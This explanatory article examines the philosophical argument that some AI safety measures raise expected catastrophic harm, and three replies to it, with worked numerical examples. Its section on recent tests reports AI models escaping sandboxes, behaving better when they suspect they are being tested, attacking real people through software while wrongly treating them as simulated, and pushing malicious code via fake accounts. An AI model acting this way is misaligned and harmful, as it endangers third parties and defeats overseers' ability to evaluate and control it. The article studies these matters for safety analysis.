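# Optimism, Mitigation and Holism: Three Replies to the Argument That AI Safety Work Makes Catastrophe Worse

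## The argument the three replies must answer

The anti-safety argument is a philosophical argument that some measures meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe increase the expected harm from it. AI safety is research, engineering and rule-making that aims to stop AI systems from causing harm, above all harm on the scale of a war or human extinction. The argument starts from the premise that AI could cause such harm and adds two assumptions. The first is that a serious failure will happen whatever anyone does, and the second is that safety measures postpone the failure while AI keeps growing more powerful. If both hold, the failure will do more damage than an earlier one would have.

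The argument first appeared in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, which the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne posted on arXiv in May 2024. Cappelen works in Hong Kong, Dever in Texas, and Hawthorne in both Australia and California. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in July 2025 (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne 2025). The published abstract matches the preprint's, with the same assumptions, three replies and three difficulties for those replies.

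The authors offer the argument as a puzzle, a case of the "apparently sound reasoning that leads to a highly implausible conclusion" that they place at the core of much interesting philosophy. Anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up. But they regard the argument as more than an exercise. They think it survives even when they weaken its main assumptions, and they call this "somewhat disturbing".

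### The doomed climber

The paper opens with a climbing example. You are watching a climber start up a rock face, and you are certain that she will fall before she finishes. At 4 feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk is a safety device in the ordinary sense, because it helps her hold on for longer, but she will still fall eventually. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, whereas she may die if she falls from much higher up. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it would be irresponsible to hand her the chalk.

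That verdict rests on three certainties: she will fall, a higher fall is worse, and chalk leads to a higher fall. The argument generalises to any kind of failure, any quantity that can rise before the failure, and any safety measure. If we are sure that the failure will occur, that a higher quantity at the first failure is worse, and that the measure raises the quantity at that point, then the measure has lower expected utility than doing nothing. For AI, the quantity is the system's power.

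The authors note one difference between the climber and AI. Above a certain height every fall is fatal, so climbing higher makes a fall no worse. They doubt that AI has such a ceiling, since a system able to kill everyone might instead enslave and torture people indefinitely. But they concede that if there is a ceiling, the argument applies only below it. A climber already at a fatal height loses nothing by taking the chalk, and she lives a little longer. Similarly, the argument gives no reason to withhold safety measures to someone who thinks that extinction is the worst possible outcome and that the next failure would already cause it.

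### From certainty to expectation

Few people are certain about any of this, so the authors build a second version that asks for less. Suppose that spikes and pillows cover the ground below the climber, so that the damage depends on where she lands as well as on how far she falls. A high fall might then turn out better than a low one. In the same way, a more powerful AI might help people to build better safety devices, and its failure might do less damage than the failure of a weaker system. The authors reply that such possibilities leave the argument standing as long as the *expected* damage still rises with height. Their "non-deterministic" version has four premises:

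1. The Certain Failure Premise: we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. The Getting Worse Premise: if we expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails, we expect a worse world.
3. The Comparison Premise: the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with the safety measure than without it.
4. The Common Decency Premise: it is wrong to do something if you expect things to go worse when you do it than when you don't.

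The conclusion follows in two steps. The measure raises the expected power of AI at its first failure (premise 3), so we should expect a worse world if we adopt it (premise 2). We should therefore not adopt it (premise 4). Premise 1 guarantees that there is a first failure to compare whether or not we adopt the measure. Without that guarantee, the comparison would leave out the futures in which AI never fails, and a good safety measure might make those futures more likely.

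In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a failure as an event that is directly responsible for the deaths of 10,000 people or more. They add that other definitions would also work, but that the choice is "delicate". On the suggested definition, neither a near miss nor an AI accident that kills 500 people is a failure. Both disasters in the argument therefore kill at least 10,000 people, and the case for withholding a safety measure is that the earlier one would be smaller. The climbing story makes this easy to miss, because the whole appeal of refusing the chalk is that the climber gets away with broken bones, even though the same footnote defines failure in her case as a fall to the ground that kills her.

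A lower threshold would make the comparison less stark and make it easier to be sure that a failure is coming. But it would make the Getting Worse Premise harder to defend, because the size of a small first accident may be weak evidence of how the world goes afterwards.

### A worked example

A small calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from the paper, makes the structure easier to see. Let the harm of a failure equal the square of the AI's power at the time:

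harm = power²

Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year. Without the safety measure, AI first fails in year 4, at power 4, and the harm is 16. With the measure, it first fails in year 10, at power 10, and the harm is 100. The units are arbitrary, and both events are large enough to count as failures. The measure delays the first failure by six years but increases its harm by 84 units.

In this example we know how powerful AI will be when it fails, so any rule on which harm rises with power would give the same verdict as squaring. When we are uncertain about that power, the shape of the rule matters, which makes another of the paper's footnotes important. It gives a "careful version" of the Getting Worse Premise, on which ranking our options by the expected power of AI at its first failure gives the same order as ranking them by expected badness.

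That condition can fail. Suppose that under one policy AI is sure to fail at power 5, with a harm of 25. Under another, it is equally likely to fail at power 1 or power 8. The second policy has lower expected power, 4.5 against 5, but higher expected harm, because the average of 1 and 64 is 32.5. The careful version of the premise is therefore false for this pair of policies. So a critic who wants to turn the argument against a particular safety measure must show that the measure raises both the average power at first failure and the expected harm.

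### Which safety measures the argument covers

The authors do not object to safety measures in general. They exempt the sterilisation of surgical instruments, maintenance checklists for aircraft, locks on front doors and names on hospital medicines. Sterilising a scalpel does not obviously help it become more dangerous over time, and locking a door does not make burglars more powerful. The second and third premises do not clearly apply in such cases.

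Aircraft are the least clear-cut of these exemptions. Cappelen and colleagues allow that checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes and so to deadlier crashes. They answer that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash, though they would worry more about a vehicle that carried millions of people at once. This is reasonable for aircraft, but defenders of AI safety might want to make the same kind of appeal to overall consequences. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether nuclear safety is exempt. At first sight the second and third premises do not apply to it, but they think the calculation could change if one nuclear accident set off others.

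Two considerations could support the Comparison Premise for AI. The first is delay. If power rises with time, whatever postpones the first failure also raises the power at which it happens. The second is acceleration, since some safety techniques make AI systems more useful and so help to fund stronger ones. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) note in *Automation and its Discontents* that alignment techniques, which aim to fit a system's behaviour to human values, have arguably been crucial to the commercial success of AI. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that people prefer. Neither consideration applies to every safety measure, so the premise needs checking case by case.

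Some readers have objected that the paper leaves out a halt to AI development, the measure many safety advocates want most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risk of extinction from AI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2023 that a pause would not be enough and that developers should shut everything down. The chalk analogy fits that proposal poorly, because a halt is more like talking the climber down, or at least keeping her at 4 feet.

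The objection is right about the climbing story, but it does not damage the argument. A halt does not raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, so the Comparison Premise is false of a halt and the conclusion does not follow. In the worked example, a halt that froze AI at power 3 would limit the harm of any later failure to 9, which is less than the 16 from doing nothing. Cappelen and colleagues seem to see this, since they list a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible policy consequences of their argument, alongside a shift away from certain kinds of safety work. The objection does show that they overstate their result when they conclude without qualification that we should not provide AI safety. A temporary pause is harder to classify. If researchers spend the pause on techniques that later postpone the first failure, and power then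 resumes its climb, the Comparison Premise may be true of the pause.

Yudkowsky's view also differs from the paper's in another way, mentioned in its last footnote. On the paper's reading, he thinks dangerous AI arrives as a single sudden event, whereas the paper describes a gradual process with rising risk. The anti-safety argument depends on the gradual picture. If AI passes from harmless to catastrophic in one jump, there can be no smaller, earlier disaster, so nobody gains anything by withholding safety work.

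### Reception

The paper has received little direct discussion. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite it only for the point that every safety technique depends on fallible people and devices and so cannot be arbitrarily reliable. They conclude that developers should combine several techniques, chosen so that they do not all fail under the same conditions. They do not address the anti-safety argument as a whole.

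Other published replies concern a sister paper, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein. It describes four ways humanity might survive AI: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban stops it, the goals of powerful systems give them no reason to destroy us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the sister paper fails to establish that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. Sterri and Skjelbred discuss the sister paper's suggestion that preventing accidents could backfire, because accidents might persuade the public to support a ban. That is also an argument against some safety work, but it depends on how the public reacts to accidents and does not need the claim that a later first failure is a worse one. Answering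 it would therefore not answer the argument discussed here.

A related dispute started from a different worry, about who controls AI. According to the abstracts on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that easier alignment would help terrorists, criminals and rogue states build AI that serves their destructive aims. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini examined that argument the same year in "Is Alignment Unsafe?". Yum's concern would arise even if nobody were certain of a failure.

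### Where the replies attack

Cappelen and colleagues sort the main replies by the premise each rejects. Optimism rejects the first premise, holding that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure is not certain. Mitigation accepts that a failure is coming but rejects the second premise, because people can limit the damage that even a powerful system does when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues classify Holism as rejecting the third premise, on the ground that single incidents are the wrong thing to compare. But Holism is a reply about overall consequences, so it seems to bear at least as much on the second premise, which is about the state of the world. They answer all three replies by appeal to the same features of AI, which they call Bottlenecking, the Perfection Barrier and Equilibrium Fluctuation.

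They allow that someone might combine the replies, with some confidence in each. The fourth premise may have exceptions, since a person who has made a promise may have to keep it even when she expects the result to be worse. But they think it "a bit desperate" to rest a defence of AI safety on such exceptions. They also leave some replies for others to develop. Extremely powerful AI might prove impossible, or people might choose not to build it. A sceptic about probability could reject the whole exercise on the grounds that we understand the future of AI too poorly to assign probabilities to its failures.

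## Optimism: can safety improve faster than danger?

Optimists usually reject the Certain Failure Premise because they have faith in human expertise, but Cappelen and colleagues also allow for optimism about AI. For instance, an AI system might recognise that AI was heading towards catastrophe and respond by destroying computer technology, including itself.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of optimism. "Simple optimism", which is what people normally mean by optimism about safety, holds that safety measures are good enough to make disasters much rarer. Cappelen and colleagues say this does not answer their argument, because rarer disasters mean a longer expected wait for the next one, which gives AI more time to grow powerful. They take seriously only "Optimistic Optimism", the view that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so that expected harm falls over time.

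### Is it enough to make disasters rarer?

The paper's argument against simple optimism depends on how disasters become rarer. If a safety measure spreads the same disasters over a longer period, the argument holds. But a measure might also create a chance that no further disaster ever happens, and then we have to weight the harm of a later failure by the probability that it occurs.

In the earlier worked example, where harm is the square of AI's power, a safety measure replaced a certain harm of 16 with a later, certain harm of 100. Suppose instead that the measure might prevent failure altogether, and that the later failure has probability *q*. The expected harm with the measure is then 100 × *q*, which is below 16 whenever *q* is below 16%. A measure with a 90% chance of permanent success would be worth adopting, even though the failure it risks is about six times as bad as the one it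 replaces. The dismissal therefore assumes Certain Failure, the premise that optimists deny.

Still, the tolerable risk shrinks quickly as the later failure gets worse. If its harm is 10,000, *q* must be below 0.16%. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways the danger might grow. High Danger is the claim that potential harm becomes extremely large as AI grows more powerful. Arbitrary Danger is the stronger claim that potential harm has no limit in the long run.

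Under High Danger, the safety target is demanding but definite. Suppose the early failure would kill 10,000 people, the minimum on the paper's suggested definition, and the later one would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If we count only deaths, the measure is worthwhile when *q* is below 1 in 800,000. Under Arbitrary Danger there is no such target, because for any positive *q* some possible harm is large enough to outweigh the measure's benefit. Safety would have to come arbitrarily close to perfection, as Cappelen and colleagues put it. They offer little support for Arbitrary Danger beyond the thought that AI might torture people forever, but much of their case against Optimism needs only High Danger.

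### Three obstacles to near-perfect safety

Cappelen and colleagues think three features of AI make sufficiently good safety unlikely. One is bottlenecking, which means that safety mechanisms depend on fallible people and things. Regulators have to set the rules, programmers have to write the safety code, and a physical device has to cut the power when someone needs to shut a system down. Cappelen and colleagues think there is realistically a hard cap on how reliable any of these can become.

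According to the Perfection Barrier, each further improvement in safety can be harder than the last. Cappelen and colleagues compare safety to darts. If the bullseye takes up 10% of the board, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner 10% of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing damage doesn't require such precision, because a powerful system would do a lot of damage even if it acted at random.

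The analogy makes it plausible that each reduction in risk is harder than the last, but it does not show that the reductions must stop, because the effort people and machines put into safety may also grow. The contrast with damage also weakens for the most extreme harms. A powerful system acting at random could kill many people, but killing everyone or keeping everyone enslaved, the harms that make the tolerable *q* so small, would probably take sustained and precise control.

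An optimist may answer that AI will do much of the safety work itself, so safety will grow along with power. The authors respond with Equilibrium Fluctuation, the argument that even if AI's capacity to protect and its capacity to harm stay evenly matched, the balance between them will vary at random, and one bad period could be catastrophic. They imagine Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman is generally ahead, but if Luthor overtakes him even briefly, there is a disaster, and the later this first happens, the worse it will be.

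Whether Luthor ever overtakes Superman depends on how Superman's lead changes. Suppose Superman starts ten points ahead and his lead rises or falls by one point each year. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the lead is certain to reach zero eventually. If the lead has a 60% chance of rising each year, the probability that it ever reaches zero is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. At 51%, the probability is about 67%. Disaster is therefore not inevitable if safety keeps a persistent advantage, as Optimistic Optimists expect it to.

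### How small risks add up

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues use the same three features to argue against "oversight", the hope that people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that aims to destroy humanity. This sister paper puts more emphasis on time. It considers whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and small risks accumulate over such a period unless they are perfectly correlated. New capabilities will keep appearing that older safety techniques do not fully control. Even if AI is safe most of the time, enough of these dangerous transitions would make destruction likely.

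The probability of surviving for *T* years is the product of the probabilities of surviving each year:

S(T) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T)

Here r₁ is the risk of destruction in year 1, r₂ is the risk in year 2 given survival through year 1, and so on. The table shows the result for four illustrative patterns of risk, none taken from the paper.

| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
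|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every decade | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| The same decline, but never below 0.01% | 98% | 89% | 36% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 95% | 93% | 91% |

When the risk halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to only 2% however long the period, so survival stays at about 98%. With a floor of 0.01% a year, the chance of survival falls well below that over 10,000 years. In the last row the risk has no floor, but it falls so slowly that the yearly risks add up without limit. Destruction is eventually certain, though it may take far longer than a few thousand years.

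The rebuttal of Optimism therefore works only if the yearly risk has a floor, or if dangerous periods do not become rare or mild fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues establish neither. A cap on reliability would put a floor under the risk, but they assert the cap without deriving it. They give a reason to expect dangerous periods to recur, but do not estimate how quickly these periods might become less frequent. They concede in the original paper that their rebuttals may rest on empirical assumptions that need more investigation. Replying to critics of the sister paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe their challenges to alignment as reasons to lower its probability of success, not as proof that it will fail. That is enough to support the sister paper's conclusion that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%, but far from enough to support the Certain Failure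 Premise.

The low threshold for what counts as a failure helps the anti-safety argument here. An event that kills 10,000 people is presumably much likelier in any given year than the end of humanity. If its yearly risk stayed at 1%, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years would be about 0.004%. But a failure that is almost certain because the threshold is low may not cause the enormous harm that makes safety measures seem not worth taking.

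Optimists also have to defend more than survival, because a rare failure can still be harmful enough to matter. Suppose the second row's risks begin in year 10 of the worked example, when AI's power is 10, and power keeps rising by one unit a year. The chance that AI ever fails is only 2%, yet the expected harm of that failure is about 16, the same as the harm of the certain early failure. If the harm doubled every decade instead, it would grow as fast as the risk shrank, and the expected harm would rise without limit. So Cappelen and colleagues are right that safety may have to improve faster than danger grows for a measure to be worthwhile over the long run, but failure can be far from certain even if it doesn't.

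The sister paper's best support for a floor is an argument about incentives. Cappelen and colleagues argue that there is no obvious equilibrium for safe AI systems. As long as the systems remain safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and nothing guarantees that the more powerful systems will be safe too. Developers may also find that giving up a little control over a perfectly controlled system makes it much more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues think this has already happened many times, as developers moved on from systems that had almost no chance of doing serious harm.

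Better safety techniques would not lower the risk of catastrophe for long if developers used them to build stronger systems until the risk returned to the level they were willing to tolerate. That level would depend on people's choices, however, and laws or public pressure could lower it.

### Do safety measures fail together?

Even if no single safety measure can exceed a certain reliability, several measures together can. Dung and Mai calculate that ten measures that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

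Real measures probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the ten are independent, except that one condition, with a probability of 0.1%, would make them all fail. The combined risk is then about 0.1%, and adding an eleventh measure with the same weakness does not reduce it. Shared weaknesses could therefore set the floor on risk that Cappelen and colleagues need.

Dung and Mai looked for such weaknesses in seven alignment techniques, checking each against seven conditions that might defeat it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two close relatives, one that uses an AI system's feedback and one in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. On their analysis all three techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

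- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems pretend to share human goals.
- Narrow training on a harmful task produces bad behaviour in many other areas.
- People or AI systems find it about as hard to judge a piece of work as to produce it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the internal features of a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find only one clear weakness in both, which is that they may fail in new situations. But they knew of no leading general-purpose system that used debate, and they call their analysis exploratory. It identifies which failures techniques might share but doesn't estimate how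 likely those failures are, so it gives a reason to expect a floor on risk without showing how high that floor is. Grossi (2025) raises a related worry in *What are the odds?*, arguing that the relations between the layers of safety in *AI Survival Stories* make destruction more likely than one might first think.

### Many AI systems checking one another

The Superman and Luthor example has only two powerful agents, but there may be many powerful AI systems. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Leonard Dung imagines a world with many superhuman systems, some or all of them with goals that conflict with ours. Even if humans controlled none of them, humanity could survive, because any system that tried to seize control would face others of similar strength. Dung compares this with human history, where no individual has had the power to destroy humanity and large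 groups find it hard to coordinate. He concludes that the sister paper's method gives only an upper bound on the probability of destruction, since it can overlook ways of surviving.

*AI Survival Stories* briefly mentioned this possibility as a limiting case of oversight to which Equilibrium Fluctuation still applied. In their reply to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues accept it as a fifth way to survive. They also agree that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They link Dung's idea to research on scalable oversight, which studies how weaker AI systems could control stronger ones.

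Their reply includes a simple model that favours Dung. If aligned and misaligned systems bargain over resources, humanity survives with a share that roughly matches the proportion of aligned systems. A cautious person would prefer that to depending entirely on whether a single dominant system is aligned. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily despite the others. Alignment might also make the aligned systems less capable and so weaken their position.

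Dung's possibility helps the optimist mainly by making the most extreme harms, such as human extinction, less likely. It gives less reason to deny Certain Failure, because rival systems could prevent any one of them from taking over and still kill far more than 10,000 people in their conflicts.

### What recent tests can show

Tests of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 offer some evidence on whether safety can improve while power grows. One kind of test places a model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

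Capability rose as well. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Measured safety and capability therefore improved together, as an optimist would hope.

However, the model may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic's audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)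 reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement in newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, so it may also be getting harder to check how models behave in actual use.

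During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software that others rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of alignment, because the suspicion may be causing it.

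Even taken at face value, the rate at which a model escapes from test sandboxes is not a yearly probability of catastrophe. A drop in that rate between two models doesn't show whether it will keep falling or level off. It is also hard to demonstrate by testing that a risk is very low. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.16%, a tester would need about 1,900 representative trials without a failure, and nobody can run representative trials of a catastrophe.

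### Gambling on utopia

In a footnote to the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues consider a more pessimistic view related to Optimism. Someone might accept that safety measures will almost certainly fail and still think them rational, because even a small chance of an AI utopia is worth the risk. They are unconvinced, because they expect AI's capacity for harm to grow faster than our ability to aim it at very good outcomes. They return to the dartboard to illustrate this. The bullseye gets harder to hit as it shrinks, while hazards around it make each miss more harmful.

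The size of the possible benefit also matters. Suppose that a safety measure has a 1% chance of leading to utopia and otherwise ends in a failure with a harm of 10,000, while doing nothing leads to a certain harm of 16. The gamble is worth taking only if utopia is at least about 99 times as good as the failure is bad. That is a demanding condition, but someone who thinks that AI could do unlimited harm may find it hard to deny that it could also do unlimited good. Whether to take the gamble would then depend on how quickly the chance of success falls as the possible benefits grow, which Cappelen and colleagues do not estimate.

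## Mitigation: can the damage of a failure be limited?

Mitigation is the attempt to make AI failure less harmful, on the assumption that it will happen. For the doomed climber, this could be a net beneath her or cushions at the foot of the rock. For AI, it means limiting how far the harm spreads and how severe it becomes. Cappelen and colleagues' examples include containment, which restricts a system's contact with the outside world, and safe interruptibility, which lets people switch a system off without teaching it to resist. With good enough cushions, a high fall might do less damage than a lower fall onto bare rock, and the Getting Worse Premise would then be false.

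Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation. If we know that an AI system will infect Alice with a potentially lethal virus tomorrow, their argument gives us no reason not to develop antivirals. Their only reservation is that some measures might encourage people to build more powerful AI faster.

In the earlier worked example, harm is the square of AI's power, and power rises by one unit a year. Suppose AI is sure to fail in year 10, when its power is 10 and the harm is 100. If a mitigation measure reassured investors so much that power grew by 1.5 units a year, AI would fail at power 15 instead, with a harm of 225. The measure would then have to cut the damage by more than about 56% to be worth having.

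### Why limiting damage is hard

Here, "Optimism, Mitigation and Holism" mainly addresses someone who fears a final AI catastrophe and hopes that mitigation will remove the fear. It argues that mitigation won't, for the same three reasons it gives against Optimism.

Bottlenecking applies to mitigation because it depends on the same fallible people, rules and devices as prevention. But mitigation can be useful without being nearly perfect. Suppose a safeguard works 90% of the time, and when it works it cuts the harm of a failure at power 10 from 100 to 20. The expected harm of a failure then falls from 100 to 28. The safeguard's unreliability matters more as power grows, because the 10% of cases in which it doesn't work contribute 10 units of expected harm at power 10 but 1,000 at power 100.

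Cappelen and colleagues apply the Perfection Barrier by comparing mitigation to undoing a ripple in a pond. Anyone can make a ripple by throwing in a rock, but cancelling it takes finely tuned interventions, which become more complicated as the ripple grows. Some harm is also irreversible. AI might rebuild destroyed infrastructure, but it couldn't bring back the dead. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that mitigation is inherently harder than prevention.

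The analogy fits repair better than containment. A quarantine doesn't cure anyone who is already ill, but it can keep an outbreak small. Death can't be reversed, but this doesn't show that we can't limit the number of deaths, and it gives us a reason to do so. The analogy is most convincing for self-reinforcing harm. Real ripples fade as they spread, whereas a virus, or an AI system that copies itself, can become harder to stop with every hour of delay.

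Equilibrium Fluctuation applies even if mitigation keeps pace on average with the damage AI can do. The gap between the best and worst outcomes widens as AI grows more powerful, so a minor lapse in mitigation could eventually be devastating. As with Optimism, much depends on whether the protective side keeps a lasting advantage. A lapse does harm only if a failure happens at the same time. If safeguards are down 10% of the time and failures happen at random, nine in ten failures will happen while the safeguards are working. However, an AI system that aimed to cause harm might disable the safeguards first, or act only when they were down.

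Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that these points show only that mitigation is hard. Mitigation that might not work is still better than none, provided that attempting it doesn't change the failure itself.

### How mitigation could do harm

They argue that mitigation can make things worse because it will rarely be completely independent of prevention. Mitigation is likely to affect when AI fails, and they see two dangers in this.

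Mitigation can be counterproductive if it delays a disaster, because AI then has longer to grow powerful. "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" acknowledges that mitigation may sometimes speed up a disaster instead. If harm is the square of AI's power, delaying an inevitable failure from power 10 to power 12 raises the harm from 100 to 144, so mitigation must cut the damage by more than about 31% to be worthwhile. The paper's version of this argument assumes that the damage at the point of failure is higher with mitigation than without it. This presupposes that mitigation reduces the damage too little to make up for the delay, which the mitigator denies.

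The other danger is that mitigation might leave the average time of failure unchanged but make very early and very late failures more likely. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the extra damage from the late failures would outweigh the damage avoided through the early ones. They compare this to a game in which you win $100 if a fair coin lands heads but lose the square of the number of flips if it lands tails. They claim that adding flips is a losing strategy even if the average time to tails stays the same, but they don't say when the game ends or how extra flips could leave that average unchanged.

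With the same numbers as before, a certain failure at power 10 has a harm of 100. If failure is instead equally likely to come at power 5 or power 15, the average power is still 10, but the expected harm is 125, the average of 25 and 225. Mitigation that spreads failures out in this way therefore lowers expected harm only if it also cuts the damage of a failure by more than 20%.

The table extends the example. The last column shows what happens if no failure can do more than 100 units of damage.

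| When AI first fails | Expected harm before any cut in damage | Cut needed to bring harm down to 100 | Expected harm if damage cannot exceed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At power 10 (no change in timing) | 100 | None | 100 |
| At power 12 (delay) | 144 | 31% | 100 |
| At power 5 or 15, equally likely (spread) | 125 | 20% | 62.5 |
| At power 7 or 17, equally likely (delay and spread) | 169 | 41% | 74.5 |
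| At power 8 (earlier failure) | 64 | None | 64 |

Cappelen and colleagues say that effective mitigation must avoid both increasing the average time to failure and spreading out the possible times. The third column shows that this is too strong, since mitigation can do both and still be worthwhile if it reduces damage enough. They also give no reason to expect mitigation to spread failures out rather than bunch them together.

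If damage is capped at 100, delay does no harm and spread is an improvement, because a late failure is no worse than the sure failure would have been and an early one is much milder. In this example, spread is an improvement with any cap between 100 and 175, even without any other cut in damage. So the spread argument works only if damage keeps rising steeply beyond the point at which AI would otherwise have failed.

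The authors' concession about a climber already at a fatal height therefore matters most for the person they address here, who fears a final catastrophe. If the expected failure would already kill everyone, and nothing could be worse than that, spreading out the possible times of failure could only help. To resist this conclusion, the authors would have to rely on their suggestion that AI might do something worse than cause extinction.

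### Handles on the rock face

Some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the mountain. The handles make a fall less likely at any given moment, so the climber gets higher before she falls, but she can grab them on the way down to slow herself. They concede that climbing with handles "could be a great idea", because the expected impact is less severe even though she falls from higher up. For instance, if handles postponed the fall from power 10 to power 12 but halved the damage, the harm would be 72 instead of 100.

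This is a large concession if much real safety work is like the handles, and there is some reason to think it is. Cappelen and colleagues say that safety techniques often mix the three replies. Their examples include adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs designed to fool it, and which the paper describes as both limiting the damage from malicious attacks and dealing with weaknesses in advance.

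Computer security offers clearer cases. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urges organisations to give each account only the permissions it needs. This gives an intruder fewer ways to reach anything valuable and limits what they can do after breaking into one account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to monitor AI agents for unusual behaviour and to plan for loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Monitoring can stop an agent before it does any damage, or before it does more.

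There is also some evidence that such measures work. The accountancy body ICAEW describes an AISI report that identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage from an incident during testing. It adds that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. This supports the mitigator, but it also fits Bottlenecking, since the safeguard depended on people paying attention.

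Other safety work is less like the handles. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is closer to chalk, because it does little to limit the damage if the training fails. Backup copies of data and stockpiles of medicine are closer to cushions. They do little to postpone a failure, so the delay argument hardly applies to them. Cappelen and colleagues leave matching their categories to actual safety research for later papers, and until that is done it is hard to say how much of that research consists of handles. A handle also has to reduce damage enough to make up for any delay, and it may fail completely. For example, a system clever enough to evade a monitor escapes both the warning and the shutdown that would have followed.

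### Evidence from cybersecurity

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. In the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

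The cuts therefore reduced the model's hacking ability, but offset only about a sixth of the increase since Kimi K3. If damage were proportional to the score, the cuts would have reduced the damage by about 10%, less than the delay or the spread in the table would require. But damage may not be proportional to the score, and there is no evidence that the cuts postponed a failure.

Their effect on the world also depends on what else attackers can use. A rival open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could use that one instead. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, and a determined user could try to train the missing skills back in.

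Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the same model as the company's most capable open-weight system of its size, with gains "in every domain". If the cuts made Moonshot more willing to release it, they helped put a more powerful system into general use. That would be close to the exception Cappelen and colleagues make for mitigation that speeds up AI development.

The NCSC's experience is more encouraging. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, but said that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used AI agents to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. Defences that keep them out count as mitigation here, because people still misuse the AI but achieve little by it.

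Good practice can prevent these attacks, but CISA has responded to numerous such incidents in US government agencies and critical infrastructure, which suggests that many organisations don't follow it. This is an everyday example of Bottlenecking. Current attacks are easy to detect because the tools are noisy, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

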